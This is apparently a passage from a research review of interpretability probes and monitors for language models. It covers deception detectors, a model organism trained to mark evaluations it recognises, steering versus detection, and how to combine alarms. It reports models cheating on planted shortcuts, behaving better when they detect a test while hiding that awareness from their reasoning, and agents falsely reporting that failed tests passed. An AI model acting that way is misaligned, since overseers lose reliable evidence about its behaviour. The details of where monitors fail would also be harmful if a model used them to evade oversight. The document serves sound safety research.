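Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, but they would still need to establish what the model believes. They could use answers where the model's written reasoning contains an explicit plan to deceive. These are clear positive examples, but this method would label unspoken deception as honest, and a probe could learn to detect only the words of the plan. Researchers could also train a false belief into a model, but they would then have to check that the model holds it. Smith and colleagues find these approaches valuable but insufficient by themselves.

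### Mechanisms and intentions

Better labels might not be enough to establish what a deception probe detects. In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector*, Angelou and Smith (2025) distinguish describing a model by its beliefs, goals and plans from describing the computation it performs. Deception belongs to the first kind of description, while probes, features and interventions belong to the second. Angelou and Smith argue that nobody has worked out in general how the two relate.

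In the most convenient case, a single direction corresponds to a single mental state. Refusal may work this way, because models appear to have a direction that reliably triggers it. But a model could also build deception out of simpler abilities, or use different mechanisms for different lies. Luikham's two nearly perpendicular directions both suppressed fabrication, which fits the last possibility.

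Angelou and Smith also consider the possibility that no part of a model's computation corresponds to deception. A chess program that searches through possible moves may often attack by moving one piece out of another's way. Each such move results from a new search, and no variable in the program represents the habit, but an opponent can still recognise it and plan for it. If deception worked like this, a probe trained on perfect labels could still fail on new cases, because the cases might share no internal signal.

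One proposal is to study the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as predicting what a user will believe, recognising one's own situation and pursuing a goal over a long period. These abilities also occur in harmless behaviour, as when a teacher predicts what a student will believe, so researchers can collect examples without waiting for a model to scheme. For the same reason, detecting one of these abilities would not be enough to detect deception.

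### Probes without a theory of deception

A monitor can be useful before anyone solves this problem. For example, an operator may want to know when a coding agent reports that a failed test passed. The operator can check the report against the logs, so the label doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs or motives. If a probe predicts such reports on new tasks, the operator can use it to choose transcripts for human review. Smith and colleagues accept this argument and suggest that detectors for well-specified behaviour in current models may be far more tractable than detectors for strategic deception.

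*AgentDecept* replays complete records of agents' work through GLM-4.7-Flash and trains separate probes for falsification, concealment and equivocation. Real examples of concealment and equivocation were scarce, so a language model wrote pairs of deceptive and honest dialogues with facts that could be checked. If the real records are mostly honest and half of the synthetic dialogues are deceptive, a probe could gain accuracy just by recognising synthetic text. Testing the probe only on real records would show how much its accuracy depends on this.

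Probes also have to improve on monitors that only read the transcript. *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts* (Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim, 2025) compares monitors with and without access to activations. Text-only monitors can perform well. When Hopkins and colleagues asked Qwen3 235B whether its transcripts contained lies, it reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 without fine-tuning. A probe may still need less compute, and it could detect lies that leave no evidence in the text. Testing whether it detects such lies requires examples that researchers can verify but a monitor reading the transcript cannot, such as the denials of knowing a user's gender in Liars' Bench.

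A probe that works on such tasks could justify sending more transcripts to reviewers, but it would be weaker grounds for pausing the deployment of a model that otherwise behaves well. Smith and colleagues point out that such a disruptive step requires evidence that the detector works on strategic deception, which a good record on false test reports doesn't provide.

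## Evaluation awareness: directions that steer behaviour but fail as detectors

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises it is being tested. The model's text may not show this, so researchers have trained a model to add a marker to its answer whenever it recognises a test. Adding one direction to this model's activations made the marker about eight times as common on a set of harmful requests. As a probe, the same direction predicted the marker no better than guessing on three of four test sets.

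### Why stated awareness is a lower bound

A safety test is informative only if the model behaves the same way in ordinary use, and some models don't. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs on a task with a planted shortcut. Adding a single line about a benchmark of agent behaviour lowered the rate to 7 per cent. The same line lowered the earlier Fable 5.1's rate only from 57 to 53 per cent. The experiment is small and tentative, but a model that works out for itself that it is being tested could change its behaviour in the same way.

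Developers usually measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the written reasoning for remarks such as "this looks like a benchmark question". This gives a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing so. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite a comparison of two Claude models by the UK AI Security Institute:

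| | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified an evaluation when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
| Mentioned an evaluation spontaneously | 11.0% | 2.3% |

Someone who counted only spontaneous mentions would have concluded that awareness had fallen by almost 80%. OpenAI also warns that reasoning about oversight may not stay readable in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

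Asking a model whether it is being tested may create the awareness the question is meant to measure, as *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) points out. The answer also doesn't reveal what the model recognised during the original task. The source of a prompt doesn't establish whether the model recognises a test either, since a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test models with jailbreaks.

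### A model that marks the tests it recognises

Donnelly and colleagues built a model organism, a model deliberately trained to have a known property. They had GPT-4.1 write 164,470 documents about a fictional company, Guild AI, whose X100 models add a section sign (§) to their answer whenever they judge that they are being evaluated. They then trained Qwen3.5 27B on the documents. The model learned to use the marker but also discussed it openly. On eight datasets, more than half of its reasoning traces contained words such as "marker".

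The next stage suppressed this discussion. Donnelly and colleagues collected answers in which the model gave the marker on benchmark questions, and answers in which it left the marker out when replying to real users from the WildChat dataset. They used DeepSeek V4 Pro to remove all discussion of tests and markers from the reasoning. They then fine-tuned the model on 5,000 edited answers, followed by 31,644 pairs that trained it to prefer the edited answer to a worse one. In half of the pairs, the worse answer also wrongly omitted the marker on a benchmark question or included it in a reply to a user.

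The original Qwen model used the section sign in fewer than 1 per cent of answers on every dataset. In 8.8 per cent of its reasoning traces it mentioned that the user might be testing it, and in 10.1 per cent it mentioned that the question looked like a test. These rates fell to 0.3 and 3.4 per cent in the trained model, so its reasoning seldom reveals what the section sign indicates.

To check what the marker means, Donnelly and colleagues changed the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. The basic version identifies the model as an X100. The other versions add that it is being evaluated, that it is deployed with a customer, or that it is not being evaluated. The table shows how often the marker appeared. MMLU and BBH test knowledge and reasoning, HarmBench consists of harmful requests, and EvalAwareBench and Triggers contain hints that may reveal that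 the model is being tested.

| Dataset | Basic prompt | "Evaluation" | "Deployed" | "Not evaluated" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 99.7% | 99.9% | 98.3% | 0.1% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 83.3% | 61.0% | 0.9% |
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 94.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 70.8% | 6.4% | 0.3% |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 87.9% | 2.3% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 62.1% | 7.6% | 0.2% |

The last column is the best evidence that the marker tracks more than the layout of a question. The MMLU questions are the same in every condition, yet one sentence almost eliminates the marker. The rise under the "evaluation" prompt is weaker evidence because some of the training answers came from that prompt. The "deployed" prompt has little effect, perhaps because someone can test a deployed model too.

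Donnelly and colleagues also compared the marker with what the original model had written about the same prompts. The marker appeared 72.4 per cent of the time when the original had remarked that a question looked like a test, against 16.5 per cent otherwise. It appeared only 10.6 per cent of the time when the original had suspected the user of testing it, against 23.7 per cent otherwise. The marker therefore signals recognition of test questions, but not suspicion about the user's purpose. This is a serious limit for safety work because, on HarmBench, the original model suspected the user in 14 per cent of traces and almost never remarked that the question looked like a test.

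### Three kinds of reader

Donnelly and colleagues tried to predict the marker from the activations before it. They fitted or constructed every reader on the original Qwen model, so none could learn the meaning of the section sign.

Donnelly and colleagues tested ten linear probes. Four are differences between the mean activations on prompts that announce an evaluation and on prompts that announce ordinary use. One of these, TH-16, averages over 16 pairs of prompts written by Hua and colleagues, such as "You are talking to an AI evaluator" and "You are talking to a real user". The other six come from reasoning traces in which the original model mentioned a test. They contrast activations just before those remarks with activations before comparable sentences from traces that never mentioned a test.

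The Jacobian Lens, by Gurnee and colleagues, projects an activation onto the model's vocabulary. A Jacobian is a table of slopes, which here describes how a small change in each coordinate at layer l alters each coordinate of the final residual stream. Averaging it over many prompts and positions gives a matrix Jₗ that stands in for all the remaining layers. The lens then computes

softmax(W · norm(Jₗh))

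where W is the matrix the model itself uses to turn its final activation into scores for words, and norm is the rescaling it applies beforehand. The result shows which words the activation inclines the model to produce. Donnelly and colleagues compared the probability of words such as "benchmark" and "graded" with that of words such as "customer" and "production", and tried 22 scoring rules in all.

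Karvonen and colleagues' Activation Oracle is a copy of the model fine-tuned to answer questions about an activation inserted into its first layer. Donnelly and colleagues asked it, "Does the model believe it is in evaluation or in deployment?" The score is the oracle's preference for the answer "evaluation" over "deployment". They tried both orders of the options because the order can bias the answer.

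### The same direction as a lever and as a detector

To steer the model, they added the TH-16 direction at six layers, spaced four apart. At each layer, the added vector was 10 per cent as long as a typical activation when steering towards evaluation and 12 per cent as long when steering towards deployment.

| Dataset | No steering | Towards evaluation | Towards deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 5.0% | 40.8% | 0.2% |
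| EvalAwareBench | 11.7% | 56.4% | 0.2% |
| Triggers | 4.8% | 45.7% | 0.0% |
| WildChat | 14.8% | 37.5% | 0.9% |
| BBH | 63.2% | 62.6% | 37.9% |

Donnelly and colleagues do not report results for steering with random directions, so some of the increase could come from general disturbance to the model. But steering towards evaluation and steering towards deployment moved the marker in opposite directions on four of the five sets, which general disturbance would not explain. Steering reduced ability only slightly, with accuracy on a separate set of questions falling by 3.6 points when steering towards evaluation and by 0.2 points when steering towards deployment.

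The readers did best at the last token before the reasoning begins. The next table gives their AUROC at that token. For the lens and the oracle, it shows the version of each with the highest median.

| Reader | WildChat | BBH | EvalAwareBench | Triggers | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH-16 probe | 0.477 | 0.931 | 0.494 | 0.443 | 0.485 |
| Best probe | 0.794 | 0.850 | 0.512 | 0.527 | 0.661 |
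| Jacobian Lens | 0.821 | 0.777 | 0.657 | 0.516 | 0.717 |
| Activation Oracle | 0.562 | 0.716 | 0.702 | 0.517 | 0.632 |

Even these medians overstate detection performance, because every BBH prompt starts with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the marker with an AUROC of 0.973. Leaving BBH out lowers the medians to 0.477 for TH-16, 0.527 for the best probe, 0.657 for the lens and 0.562 for the oracle.

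The best version of each reader was also chosen after the scores were known. As a control, Donnelly and colleagues scored 12 neutral directions the same way as the probes. At this position, the 95th percentile of the neutral scores has a median of 0.692, so the best of the ten evaluation probes, at 0.661, did no better than the top neutral directions. The lens scored slightly above 0.692, but that score came from the best of 22 scoring rules. The original Qwen model, without the oracle's training, scored at most 0.580 on the oracle's task, so the training added only about 0.05.

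The lens reached 0.821 on WildChat, so it might still help someone choose which of those transcripts to review. But no reader did much better than chance on Triggers, and without marker labels an operator couldn't tell which kind of traffic a reader works on.

### How a direction can push a decision without tracking it

A direction can influence a model's decision and still be useless for detecting it if activations have the same projection onto that direction on all the prompts in question. The best direction for detection is usually not the best one for steering, but that alone doesn't explain why a direction that steers well fails completely as a detector.

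Suppose the model adds the marker when a + b exceeds 1, where a measures how much the question looks like a test and b measures how clearly the text is labelled as one. Four ordinary prompts have a = 0.2, 0.6, 1.1 and 1.3. None is labelled as a test, so b = 0 for all four, and the model marks the last two. A probe for b outputs zero on every prompt, so its AUROC for predicting which prompts the model marks is 0.5. Adding 0.5 to b makes the model mark the second prompt too, and adding 1 makes it mark all four.

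Steering along a direction v works if the later layers respond to v, but v works as a probe only if v·h differs between marked and unmarked prompts.

This would fit the way TH-16 was made. Its 32 source prompts explicitly state a setting, while the model organism usually has to infer a test from cues in the question. Results for another probe support the explanation. Donnelly and colleagues built that probe from the direction between two system-prompt sentences, one of which raised the marker rate on HarmBench to 94.3 per cent while the other reduced it to zero. The probe had a median AUROC of 0.445. Researchers could test the explanation directly by mixing prompts that state a setting with prompts that don't. If the explanation is right, TH-16 should separate these two groups well, even though it can't predict the marker within either one.

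The size of the push may matter as well, because ordinary prompts may never move the activations as far along TH-16 as steering did.

The best probe was also weak at steering the model in one direction. Donnelly and colleagues compared steering directions on a separate set of WildChat prompts, where the marker rate started at 4.4 per cent. At the same relative steering strength, TH-16 raised the rate to 23.6 per cent and the best probe raised it to only 12.9 per cent. The two were about equally effective at steering towards deployment.

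Other experiments have found the reverse conflict. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), probes separated evaluation prompts from ordinary ones well, but adding the contrastive direction at a single layer barely affected behaviour in three models. The effect, measured as a change in AUROC, never exceeded 0.017. The paper concludes that the intervention has to be stronger and spread over several layers, which is consistent with the model organism, where steering at six layers worked. An operator who tried only one layer might discard a direction that the model can use.

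*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) steered models to acknowledge a cue in the prompt. Here too, across four kinds of cue on one benchmark, the effect of steering had no relationship with the AUROC of a probe for the same behaviour in any model tested.

### Was the test fair to the readers?

The strongest objection is that Donnelly and colleagues fitted the detectors on one model and tested them on another. Training on the Guild AI documents may have changed how the model encodes a test, in which case detectors fitted on the original would measure the wrong direction. An operator would normally fit a probe on the model in use. However, TH-16 also came from the original model and still steered the new one, so at least part of the old encoding kept its effect.

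A probe trained on the marker itself would help show whether the activations contain the information. If it predicted the marker on new datasets, the information would be decodable and the ten probes would have missed it. If it also failed, the information might be absent at that point or present in a form that a linear probe can't decode. Donnelly and colleagues deliberately built the readers without marker labels, since nobody has such labels for an ordinary model. Their results show that these readers don't transfer, but not that the activations lack the information.

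Position could also matter. The four contrastive directions come from the last token of a one-line prompt, while the probes read much longer conversations. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* found that one of its sentiment results depended largely on whether the probe read a full review or the shorter prompt used for steering.

The marker may also be partly random. Donnelly and colleagues ran the same 200 prompts eight times and found stable marker rates, but a stable average doesn't mean that the same prompts receive the marker each time. On EvalAwareBench, the rate averaged 11.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points between runs. If every prompt had the same 11.9 per cent chance in each run, the standard deviation would be about 2.3 points, only slightly more. On BBH, the standard deviation was 1.1 points, compared with 3.4 if every prompt had the same chance,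 so the marker there depends mostly on the prompt. Eight runs allow only a rough estimate. Still, no detector could fully predict a marker that depends on chance events later in the answer, and this may explain part of the poor results on EvalAwareBench.

Finally, the model was trained to produce the marker on benchmark questions and penalised for producing it on WildChat, so it may partly have learned to recognise the sources of its training data. The "not evaluated" prompt shows that this isn't the whole explanation. Donnelly and colleagues consider their setting easy because the model relies on conspicuous cues and has to show in its answer that it recognises a test. Recognition could be harder to detect in a model that gave no sign of it.

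### Probes that read the format

Benchmark questions differ from ordinary requests in both layout and purpose. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separated the two in Llama 3.1 8B. A standard probe learned to distinguish benchmark questions from casual user requests of similar length. Devbunova then had a language model rewrite user requests as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems, without mentioning a test. Devbunova trained a second probe on all four kinds of prompt in the table, which shows how often each probe labelled prompts "evaluation".

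| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| User requests in benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Casual user requests | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Casual lines from a dialogue test | 0.0% | 100.0% |

Rewriting the requests in an academic tone had almost no effect, so the standard probe was responding to structure and not to formality.

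The second probe's success is less certain than it looks. Its casual "evaluation" prompts are the opening lines of dialogues from MuTual, a dataset for testing reasoning about conversations. A single opening line may give no sign of a test, so the standard probe's 0.0 per cent could be correct. Devbunova also trained and tested the second probe on the same four sources, so it may have learned to recognise each source by its style.

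Neither probe classified any HarmBench prompt as an evaluation, which is consistent with the model organism's low marker rate on that benchmark. But Devbunova notes that *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* found that its probes on Llama 3.3 70B consistently flagged safety benchmarks. The studies used different models and different training text, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

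A probe's direction also depends on the wording of its training prompts. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) wrote six ways to announce an evaluation and six ways to announce ordinary use, then combined them into 36 pairs around identical task text. Directions from the same pair but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with an average of 0.37 for directions from different pairs. In four Qwen2.5 models, changing just the wording for ordinary use moved the correlation between model size and probe score from +0.94 to −0.82. A researcher could therefore report that awareness grows or shrinks with size, depending on the wording they chose. Differences between the models accounted for 0.8 per cent of the variance in the scores.

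Noël recommends using many wordings. TH-16 averages over 16 pairs, yet it predicted the marker no better than probes built from one or four pairs, so an unlucky choice of wording is probably not the main reason it failed.

Format can also be a cause of evaluation awareness rather than a confound. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists rigid formatting and memory of known benchmarks among the reasons a model may give for recognising a test. If a model concludes from a multiple-choice layout that it faces an exam, a good detector has to distinguish the model's representation of the layout from that conclusion. The model organism makes this testable. On MMLU, the "not evaluated" prompt leaves the questions unchanged but cuts the marker rate from 99.7 to 0.1 per cent. A probe that reads only the format would flag the questions in both conditions.

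### What the system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on evaluation awareness in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but measure it differently. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools examine each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the findings from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43 per cent of the transcripts reached that level, against 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

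These figures depend on how well the readouts work. Donnelly and colleagues tested two readers from Anthropic's publications, a contrastive pair from the Opus 4.7 card and a Jacobian Lens score. Just before the reasoning, their median AUROCs were 0.555 and 0.531. These results don't refute the audit, in which an investigator reviews whole transcripts of a different model, but they are a reason to run the same procedure on a model with known labels. cheema objects that the card barely estimates how awareness changed the model's behaviour.

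Steering can provide such an estimate. *Igor Ivanov's Shortform* quotes an Anthropic system card, apparently for Opus 4.6. Steering with one contrastive vector reduced the model's stated awareness of being tested and moderately increased misaligned behaviour, while random vectors had much smaller effects. The steered model still misbehaved less than an unsteered Sonnet 4.5. *Evaluation Awareness* summarises similar experiments with the later Claude Mythos Preview. Suppressing the vectors for test awareness and related concepts made the model cooperate more with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking.

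Both sets of results indicate that awareness of a test probably holds back some bad behaviour. But across the six steering conditions for Mythos Preview, more awareness tended to go with more misalignment, whereas in the earlier model it went with less. Six conditions are too few to show a general pattern.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures evaluation awareness from the chain of thought. In simulated coding work, 9.6 per cent of Astra's trajectories showed it, compared with 2.8 per cent of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, found stated awareness in 41.1 per cent of Astra's samples in its own tests, and in 50.6 per cent when the model reasoned at maximum effort. Apollo concluded that Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in those tests was not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

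Both companies report more awareness in their newer models, but their figures aren't comparable. If a model stopped writing about tests but still recognised them, OpenAI's figure would fall and Anthropic's might not. This is a practical concern for Astra, because OpenAI found it better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought. OpenAI says it is investigating alternatives, including monitoring activations.

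OpenAI also checked whether awareness explained Astra's better behaviour. Astra had 53 per cent fewer serious misalignment flags than GPT-5.6 Sol across all the simulated coding tasks, and about 57 per cent fewer on tasks where neither model voiced any awareness. Stated awareness therefore doesn't account for the improvement, but Astra may have recognised some of these tasks as tests without saying so.

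## Which method supports which claim, and how a monitor should combine them

Operators have to respond to alarms long before researchers agree on what a model represents, and the right response depends on which claim the alarm supports. An alarm from a probe may be good evidence that a user has asked for something harmful but poor evidence that the model will provide it.

### Five claims and the evidence they need

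| Claim | Evidence it needs | What does not establish it |
|---|---|---|
| The request is harmful | A detector that separates harmful from harmless requests from new sources, at the threshold in use | A high score on familiar data, or a steering effect |
| The response will be unsafe | A detector that predicts labelled responses, including among harmful requests alone | Accurate detection of harmful requests |
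| The model holds this concept | A signal that follows the concept when topic, wording and format change, and that the model uses and can get wrong | One accurate probe, or a feature with a fitting label |
| The concept drives behaviour | Edits of normal size that change behaviour as predicted, do more than random edits and leave other abilities intact | Probe accuracy, or a feature's alignment with a probe |
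| Nothing unexpected is present | A nearly complete account of what influences the model's behaviour, and a record of finding hidden problems | A silent probe, a missing feature or an ablation without effect |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's causal ladder, where evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on a higher one. The lowest rung covers associations, such as whether an activation predicts refusal. The middle rung covers the effects of interventions, such as whether changing the activation makes refusals more common. The top rung covers counterfactuals about a single case, such as whether a certain change would have made the model refuse a jailbreak that succeeded.

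Researchers can rerun a network on the same prompt with one activation changed, so single cases are easier to study than in medicine. But they still have to decide what to hold fixed. In the film-review experiment, holding attention fixed removed most of one patch's effect.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues compared the wording of 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them. Readers could take roughly half of the claims as stronger than the evidence allowed, often because of a verb such as "encodes", which the field may use by convention rather than as a deliberate causal claim.

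### A harmful request and a safe refusal

Recognising harmful requests is easy to confuse with predicting unsafe responses, because unsafe responses mostly follow harmful requests. *Latent Safety Probes* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tests the two separately. In one example, a prompt asked Llama 3.1 8B for a graphic depiction of domestic violence, and the model refused. A probe for harmful requests correctly gave the prompt a score of 0.998, and a probe for unsafe responses correctly gave it 0.069.

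The behavioural probe read the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Li and colleagues labelled a response unsafe if at least three of four language models classified it as unsafe. They used 1,000 prompts for each model they probed, half of them harmful, and never put copies of the same request in both the training and test data.

| Model | Unsafe responses | AUROC, all requests | AUROC, harmful requests only | AUROC of a pure request detector |
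|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 0.983 | 0.973 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42 | 0.889 | 0.850 | 0.76 |
| Mistral 7B | 174 | 0.899 | 0.810 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 52 | 0.938 | 0.898 | 0.76 |

The last column, which is not from the study, gives the calculated AUROC of a hypothetical detector that identifies harmful requests perfectly but has no information about the response. The calculation assumes that every unsafe response followed a harmful request. For Llama, this detector ranks the 49 prompts that led to unsafe responses above all 500 harmless prompts, but it does no better than chance at ranking them above the other 451 harmful prompts. Its AUROC is therefore (500 + 0.5 × 451)/951, or 0.76.

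A probe can therefore reach a behavioural AUROC of 0.76 without any information about behaviour, so the scores within harmful requests are better evidence. Llama's 0.973 shows that its activations can be used to predict well whether the model will comply. For Mistral, a perfect detector of harmful requests would come within about 0.10 of the probe's overall score.

The probes for harmful requests also worked on 800 prompts from a different dataset, with an AUROC of 0.873 to 0.886, compared with 0.607 for a classifier based on word frequencies. Li and colleagues did not test whether the behavioural probes also transfer, because the new dataset has labels only for requests.

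The small number of unsafe responses makes some scores imprecise. The 95 per cent interval is 0.967 to 0.995 for Llama but 0.807 to 0.947 for Qwen3. The judges may also make the same mistakes, and no human labels are available to check them against. Li and colleagues withdrew figures on human agreement from an earlier draft because they could not recover the labels. All the behavioural results come from one scenario, in which the text around a request suggests either a test or ordinary use, and from models with at most 12 billion parameters.

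### Eleven tests for a probe

Before this experiment, Li and colleagues had checked an earlier set of probes in five scenarios. They wrote down eleven tests in advance: eight for predictions, two for causal claims, and one stress test without a pass mark.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Examples contrast the intended concept | Partial; 4 of 22 checks failed |
| Layer | The probe reads a middle or late layer | Passed |
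| Rewording | AUROC falls by less than 0.15 | Passed; it fell by 0.007 |
| New kinds of harm | AUROC of at least 0.75 | Passed |
| Length | Matching lengths changes AUROC by at most 0.05 | Partial |
| Real conversations | AUROC of at least 0.70 | Partial; passed on the 4 of 8 datasets tested |
| Input alone | The probe beats one that reads only the input embeddings by 0.10 | Passed in most cases |
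| Shuffled labels | AUROC falls to between 0.45 and 0.55 | Passed in most cases |
| Agreement of interventions | Rank correlation of at least 0.6 for all three pairs of methods | Failed in all four models |
| Specificity | Ablation leaves other abilities intact | Llama passed, Qwen3 failed, the others untested |

The stress test found that the earlier probes' scores are not robust to deliberate tampering.

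Passing these tests did not guarantee sound data. In the scenario about tests and ordinary use, the prompts contained item numbers that correlated with the labels. The rewording test replaced words with synonyms but kept the numbers, so it could not expose this problem. Some requests also appeared in both the training and test data. The later experiment, which reached an AUROC of 0.983, corrected both faults and used new probes, so the earlier passes and failures don't apply to it.

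The earlier probes' advantage also depended on what Li and colleagues compared them with. The probes' AUROC was about 0.40 higher than that of a list of 16 text patterns that indicate a refusal. On harmful requests, the probes scored 0.98 and a pool of three safety classifiers scored 0.90. On unsafe responses, the probes scored 0.83 and the pool scored 0.84. Compared with the best single classifier for each task, the probes scored 0.018 higher on harmful requests and 0.010 lower on unsafe responses. Both sides' scores in this last comparison are somewhat inflated, because Li and colleagues picked the best probe and the best classifier after seeing the results.

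In another scenario, where the prompts changed the model's persona, the length of Llama's response predicted the label better than the probe did (AUROC 0.995 versus 0.728). When requests mixed two languages, the probes did about as well as guessing, even after training on ten languages. When users pressed the model to agree with them, the judges often disagreed about which responses were unsafe, so the labels were a poor standard for testing any detector.

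### Three interventions with different rankings

To test whether interventions agreed, Li and colleagues compared three methods. One steered along the direction of a logistic probe, one used gradients to estimate the effect of patching, and one learned a single direction with DAS. They ranked the prompts by the size of each method's effect and required a rank correlation of at least 0.6 between every pair of rankings.

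| Model | Steering and DAS | Gradient estimate and either of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | −0.20 to 0.05 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.64 | −0.20 to 0.05 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.58 | −0.20 to 0.05 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.44 | −0.20 to 0.05 |

The last column gives the range across all four models. Steering and DAS agreed most closely, but both edit the activation along a line, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between unrelated methods would be.

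Although the methods failed the agreement test, a separate check found that intervening on these directions changed refusal rates on new prompts by 70.8 percentage points in Llama and 45.8 in Gemma. An intervention can have a large average effect even if the methods rank the prompts differently by the size of the effect. If one method raises the chance of refusal on three prompts by 0.30, 0.31 and 0.32, and another raises it by 0.32, 0.31 and 0.30, the rank correlation is −1 although no two effects differ by more than 0.02. Gradient estimates can also be wrong for large edits when the output has levelled off.

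Li and colleagues chose the threshold of 0.6 themselves and acknowledge that it needs calibration. Until it is calibrated, comparing each intervention with random edits of equal size is a better test of whether a direction affects behaviour. The agreement test is more useful for judging explanations of individual answers, because those explanations shouldn't depend on the choice of method.

Qwen3's failure on specificity is also weak evidence. Ablation lowered its score on 100 arithmetic word problems by only three, from 25 to 22. Before ablation, the model scored only 10.6 per cent on a four-option multiple-choice test, where guessing would average 25 per cent, which suggests a fault in the set-up.

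### Does a monitor need causal evidence?

Joshi and colleagues argue that we can't judge whether a result will generalise from predictive success alone. A probe may predict refusal because an earlier layer encodes some other concept that affects both the activation and the refusal. The probe then fails on new text where that connection disappears.

Neel Nanda and colleagues propose a "pragmatic" approach that judges interpretability methods by their success on measurable tasks chosen to represent a real goal. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on such a task is informative only if it rules out explanations that would work on the task but fail on the goal. They cite the poor results of SAE probes on shifted data as an example.

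Joshi and colleagues' argument is strongest for claims about mechanisms. An alarm needs only a lasting association, as when a falling barometer predicts a storm without causing it. They partly accept this, since they require less evidence for yes-or-no classification than for steering or for editing what a model knows. Causal influence also doesn't guarantee good detection. The evaluation-awareness direction, for example, steered the model but couldn't predict the marker.

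Causal knowledge still helps to anticipate failures. Someone who knows that a barometer measures air pressure can predict that it will mislead in a pressurised cabin. Someone without that knowledge would have to think of testing it there. The DeepMind team found the question-mark problem by looking at dictionary features, before it could cause errors in use.

When a probe is used as an alarm, repeated tests on varied, realistic text are more important than the causal evidence that an edit or an explanation would need. Retraining the model can break the association that the probe relies on, so the operator has to test the probe again afterwards, even if nothing about the users has changed.

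### What agreement between two detectors is worth

Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, so a million answers include 100 deceptive and 999,900 honest ones. A probe catches 95 per cent of the deceptive answers and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the honest ones. A text classifier catches 60 per cent and wrongly flags 5 per cent. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct.

| Alarm rule | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
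|---|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both, with independent errors | 57 | 500 | 10.2% |
| Both, if the classifier repeats half of the probe's false alarms | 57 | 5,000 | 1.1% |
| Either one, with independent errors | 98 | 59,494 | 0.2% |

The classifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of all honest answers whether or not its errors overlap with the probe's. Testing each detector separately therefore can't reveal how much their agreement is worth. The relevant calculation is

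odds after both alarms = odds before × (d₁/f₁) × (d₂/f₂)

where d₁ and f₁ are the probe's detection and false positive rates, and d₂ and f₂ are the classifier's rates among answers that the probe has already flagged. With independent errors, the classifier multiplies the odds by 0.60/0.05 = 12. If it repeats half of the probe's false alarms, it multiplies them by only 0.60/0.50 = 1.2.

An operator can estimate f₂ by running the classifier on honest answers that the probe wrongly flagged and measuring how often it flags them too. About 100 answers are enough to tell a rate of 5 per cent from one of 50 per cent. The two detectors are likely to make the same mistakes if they learned from the same examples. For instance, a probe and a dictionary feature that both respond to talk of deception will both flag an honest article about fraud. Checking the agent's report against its logs is less likely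 to produce the same false alarm.

The operator's best response depends on how much agreement between the detectors raises the probability of deception. Suppose missing a deceptive answer is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary review and 50 times as bad as blocking an honest answer. An action that does harm C when the answer is honest and prevents harm H when it is deceptive is worthwhile if the probability of deception exceeds C/(C + H). The threshold is about 0.1 per cent for review and 2 per cent for blocking. An alarm from the probe alone justifies a review. Alarms from both detectors justify blocking if their errors are independent, but only a review if half of the false alarms overlap.

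Reviewing an answer only when both the probe and the classifier flag it would miss 38 of the 95 deceptive answers that the probe caught. It is better to review the probe's alarms and use the classifier to decide which to read first.

### Probes in production

Google has put probes for cyber misuse into user-facing versions of Gemini. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested candidate probes on the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it read users' prompts. False alarms are hard to avoid because harmful cyber prompts resemble legitimate requests from security staff. The table compares four probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, called separately as a classifier. The long prompts in these tests came close to a million tokens, and the disguised attacks hide a harmful request in a story.

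| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long ordinary prompts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 70.5% | 47.6% |
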